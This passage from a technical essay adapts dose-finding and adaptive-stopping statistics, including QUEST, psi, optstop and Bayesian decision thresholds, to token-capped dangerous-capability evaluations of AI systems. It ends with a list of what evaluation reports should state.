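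Suppose an evaluator wants the 50% threshold and guesses success rates of 20%, 35%, 50%, 65% and 80% at caps of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 million tokens. One common curve raises each guess to the power exp(β), where β has a standard normal prior. The first run, at 4 million tokens, fails. The posterior mean of β rises from 0 to 0.50, which lowers the estimates to 7%, 18%, 32%, 49% and 69%, so the next run goes to 8 million. If that run succeeds, the posterior mean falls to 0.05 and the choice returns to 4 million. The up-and-down method would give the same sequence of caps, but here each choice uses all earlier runs, so later results change it less.

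Wheeler and colleagues explain that fitting a one-parameter curve can reliably identify the target dose even if the curve is inaccurate at doses further away. Adding a second parameter gives a better estimate of the whole curve, but reaching the target usually takes longer.

Fils, Kapessidou and colleagues (2023), in *A Monte Carlo simulation study comparing the up and down*, compared the three methods on known curves with 25 possible doses. To estimate the 95% dose, the up-and-down method used 90 patients, and its estimate was too low. The biased coin used 100, and from some high starting doses it gave no estimate in 50% to 90% of simulations. Continual reassessment used 20 to 50 on average and always gave an estimate. But it was the only method allowed to stop early, so better dose placement doesn't fully explain its advantage. When the curve was shallow, all three methods missed the 95%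 dose.

Psychophysicists, who measure things like the faintest light a person can see, developed Bayesian methods for choosing the next trial. In QUEST, which Andrew Watson and Denis Pelli published in 1983, the experimenter fixes the slope, floor and ceiling of the curve and keeps a posterior for the threshold alone. The experimenter runs each trial at the current best estimate of the threshold. If the assumed slope is wrong, the final interval can be too narrow or too wide.

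The psi method, which Leonid Kontsevich and Christopher Tyler introduced in 1999, also estimates the slope. For every possible dose, it calculates the posterior after a success and after a failure, then the average uncertainty that would remain. This uncertainty is measured as entropy, which is 1 bit for two equally likely possibilities. The method then selects the dose that would leave the least uncertainty.

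For example, suppose the threshold is equally likely to be 2 or 8 million tokens, and the slope is 2 logits per doubling. A run at 4 million tokens removes 0.47 bits of uncertainty on average, while a run at 2 or 8 million removes 0.26. An evaluator using the psi method would therefore run at 4 million. But two runs at 2 million use the same number of tokens in total and remove 0.46 bits on average, so the two options are almost equally informative per token.

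### When runs take hours and overlap

All these methods work best when each result arrives before the evaluator chooses the next run. Forty runs of five hours each take more than eight days in sequence, but less than one day in four batches of ten run in parallel. Over a long sequence, the developer might also update the system, so the early and late runs would measure different versions.

Running in batches shortens the evaluation, but each choice is based on fewer results. Wheeler and colleagues say that dosing one patient at a time gives the most accurate results. In simulations by Fils and colleagues, groups of two came closer to the target than groups of four and needed a third to two-thirds fewer patients. Since testing a single dose gives almost no information about the slope, an evaluator can spread each batch over two or three doses, or run several up-and-down sequences in parallel.

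Successful runs also tend to finish first. Suppose ten runs start together with a cap of 8 million tokens, and four succeed within 4 million. At that point the finished runs have a 100% success rate, because a failed run ends only when it reaches the cap. A rule based only on finished runs would lower the cap too soon. The analyst should include the other six as censored runs that have not succeeded within 4 million tokens. For the same reason, the analyst should let any runs still in progress when a stopping rule takes effect finish, and include their results.

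### What adaptive stopping saves

AISI's optstop software applies these ideas to large question sets. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, August 2026) describes a hierarchical model that stops testing a group of questions once the 97% credible interval for its average score is narrower than 5 percentage points. The model can also stop repeating a single question. The test covered nine combinations of score type and performance level, each with about 200 questions and ten repeats. The evaluators completed every run, then checked where the software would have stopped.

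Shortening the evaluations would have saved 57% to 97% of the runs. On a scale from 0 to 1, scores from the shortened evaluations differed from the full ones by 0.006 on average and at most 0.022. In a stricter, question-by-question comparison, six of the nine cases met the chosen standard for equivalence and three were undecided.

Agreement with the full run doesn't show that the intervals are right, since both scores come from the same questions. In a separate simulation with known true rates, nominal 94% intervals contained the true value only about 80% of the time. Pilditch attributes the gap to small samples and to the indirect way the model estimates the population average. The indirect estimate alone accounts for nearly all of the gap, because the interval covers the average over the questions asked, while the true value in the simulation was the average over all questions of that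 kind. The choice of questions added as much variance as the repeats did, so the interval left out half the variance, which would reduce its coverage from 94% to 82%.

The stopping rule can stop too early when successes are rare. In a test with synthetic data and a true success rate of 0.65%, the plain rule stopped after 120 runs with an estimate of 2.7%. A safeguard that multiplies the interval's width by five before checking it delayed the stop to 910 runs, when the estimate was 0.8%. But this test applied the safeguard to any estimate below 10%, while the default setting applies it only below 1%. If the software uses the same estimate to decide when to apply the safeguard, the default setting would not have applied it at 2.7%.

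The software also has a fallback rule that ends the evaluation when the interval is barely narrowing. At that point, further runs would add little precision, even if the interval is still wide. With only a handful of runs in total, stopping early can't save any runs, because a 97% interval 5 points wide takes about 1,900 runs for one task with a success rate near 50%.

Adaptive allocation can also help rank systems. *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking* (Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues, August 2026) replayed 37 translation contests that people had already scored in full, with an average of 15 systems and 570 items per contest. Its main method scores every system on five items, then picks the next system to score with probability proportional to 1/rank, so the current leader is picked twice as often as the runner-up, on average.

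Zouhar and colleagues measured success with Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if every pair of systems is in the right order and −1 if every pair is reversed. When the top places were given extra weight, the correlation averaged 0.924 with equal allocation and 0.951 with the adaptive method. Ignoring ties, this means the weighted share of wrongly ordered pairs fell from 3.8% to 2.5%. When all places were weighted equally, the adaptive method did slightly worse than equal allocation, with a correlation of 0.885 compared with 0.892. They compare accuracy at equal budgets and don't report what percentage of the budget the adaptive method saves.

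The order of the items matters too. When easy items came first, systems with few scores looked better than they were, and the adaptive method's correlation dropped to 0.849. A model that estimated each item's difficulty and filled in the missing scores raised the correlation to 0.903.

An evaluator checking several systems against a decision threshold should give more runs to those whose intervals include the threshold, rather than try to rank the systems. Ranking would give the fewest runs to a system that is weak overall but has one dangerous skill.

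### Stopping when the result looks good

Suppose an evaluator will declare a system safe once the one-sided 95% upper bound on the system's success rate falls below 10%. That happens after 29 runs with no successes, 46 with one, 61 with two or 76 with three. If the true rate is exactly 10%, an evaluator who does 76 runs and checks the bound only at the end will wrongly declare the system safe 4.7% of the time. If the evaluator checks after every run and stops as soon as the bound falls below 10%, the chance of a wrong declaration by run 76 is 10.3%. With no limit on the number of runs, the evaluator is certain to declare the system safe eventually.

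The 95% guarantee covers one analysis at a planned sample size. Each extra look at the data is another chance to get the desired result by luck, and the evaluator stops only when that result appears. The simplest correction is to plan the number of looks in advance and divide the 5% error rate equally between them. With four looks, each would use a 98.75% bound.

A Bayesian posterior doesn't need this correction. It depends only on the prior and the results, so 21 straight failures give the same posterior whether the evaluator planned 21 runs or decided to stop after seeing those failures. Pilditch calls this the stopping rule principle. If true success rates follow the prior, fewer than 10% of the systems that an evaluator clears at a posterior risk below 10% will be above the threshold.

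That guarantee holds on average over systems and may not hold for a particular one. Suppose the evaluator uses a uniform prior and clears a system as soon as the probability that its success rate exceeds 10% falls below 10%. A system with a true rate of 12% would be cleared by run 64 in about 12% of evaluations.

The principle also fails if the prior changes with the data. Pilditch acknowledges this for the part of optstop that decides when to stop repeating a single question, where the prior depends on the observed success rate. The principle does not protect against a wrong curve, an unrepresentative order of tasks, or an evaluator who reports only the best result from several prompts. The raw success rate at the stopping point can also be biased, so the report should give the posterior.

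Dose-finding trials often stop when the recommended dose stops changing. *A Brief Overview of Adaptive Designs for Phase I Cancer Trials* mentions stopping after six patients at the same dose, and Fils and colleagues stopped after eight if the next patient would also get that dose. A stable recommendation can still be imprecise. For example, four successes in eight runs at one cap give an exact 95% interval of 16% to 84% for the success rate.

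### From a posterior to a decision

Let P be the posterior probability that the system has crossed the decision line. If the evaluator doesn't act, the expected cost is P times the cost of a miss. If the evaluator acts, it is (1 − P) times the cost of a false alarm. When a miss costs R times as much as a false alarm, acting is cheaper if

P > 1 / (1 + R)

With R = 9, the evaluator should act whenever P is above 10%.

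Suppose the capability threshold is a 10% success rate on some dangerous task. With a uniform prior, n straight failures leave a probability of 0.9ⁿ⁺¹ that the true rate is above 10%. This probability is 10.9% after 20 failures and 9.8% after 21, so 21 is the smallest number that justifies not acting. The evaluator needs 37 runs in total if one succeeds and 51 if two succeed. With no successes, a 5% threshold requires 44 runs and a 1% threshold requires 229.

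The count depends heavily on the prior and the cost ratio. The table gives the number of straight failures needed for a line at 10%:

| Prior | R = 1 | R = 9 | R = 19 | R = 99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 6 | 21 | 28 | 43 |
| Sceptical, Beta(1, 9) | 0 | 13 | 20 | 35 |
| Even chance that success is impossible, otherwise uniform | 0 | 4 | 7 | 16 |
| Predecessor succeeded in 3 of 10 runs, Beta(4, 8) | 26 | 54 | 65 | 86 |

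A zero means that not acting is the better choice under the prior alone. With R = 9, the number of failures needed ranges from 4 to 54, depending on the prior. After the same 21 failures, the probability of being over the line is 9.8% under the uniform prior and 60% under the prior based on the predecessor. An evaluator should therefore fix the prior and the cost ratio before the first run.

These counts apply to independent runs on the task that defines the line, but not when the line is set on the average over a group of tasks.

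### When another run is worth its price

Reaching 21 failures shows which decision is better at that point, but it doesn't show that testing should stop. Another run is worth paying for if its result could change the decision and the expected saving exceeds its cost. With the uniform prior and R = 9, the value of the next run is:

| Straight failures so far | Better decision now | Value of one more run, as a share of the cost of a false alarm |
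|---|---|---|
| 0 to 19 | Act | 0 |
| 20 | Act | 1.5% |
| 21 | Don't act | 9.4% |
| 25 | Don't act | 4.9% |
| 30 | Don't act | 1.8% |
| 36 | Don't act | 0 |

The next run is most valuable just after the evidence starts to favour not acting. The chance of a success on that run is 1 in 23, but a success would raise P to 32% and could prevent a very costly miss. If a false alarm costs $1 million, the run is worth up to about $94,000. After 36 failures, a single success would no longer change the decision.

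At the start, a single run has zero expected value because no single result can change the decision. A batch of 50 runs could change it, and the batch's expected value is about 3% of the loss from a false alarm. The evaluator should therefore compare the value of whole batches with their cost, especially when runs have to start in parallel.

### What the report must state

A reader can check a threshold claim only if the report includes:

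- The exact system, tools, feedback and scoring, and how many prompts or scaffolds the evaluator tried before the reported runs.
- The token and time caps, and whether the system knew about them.
- The number of runs on each task, including runs that crashed, stopped early or cheated, and how the analysis counted them.
- The estimate from the system's own runs, next to any pooled estimate.
- Every prior, with the result under at least one reasonable alternative.
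- The stopping rule, when the evaluator wrote it, how often they looked at the results, and which condition ended the testing.
- The success rate at half the cap as well as at the full cap, with intervals, so that readers can judge whether the curve was still rising.
- For a decision, the line in measurable terms, the cost ratio, and the posterior probability that the system has crossed it.
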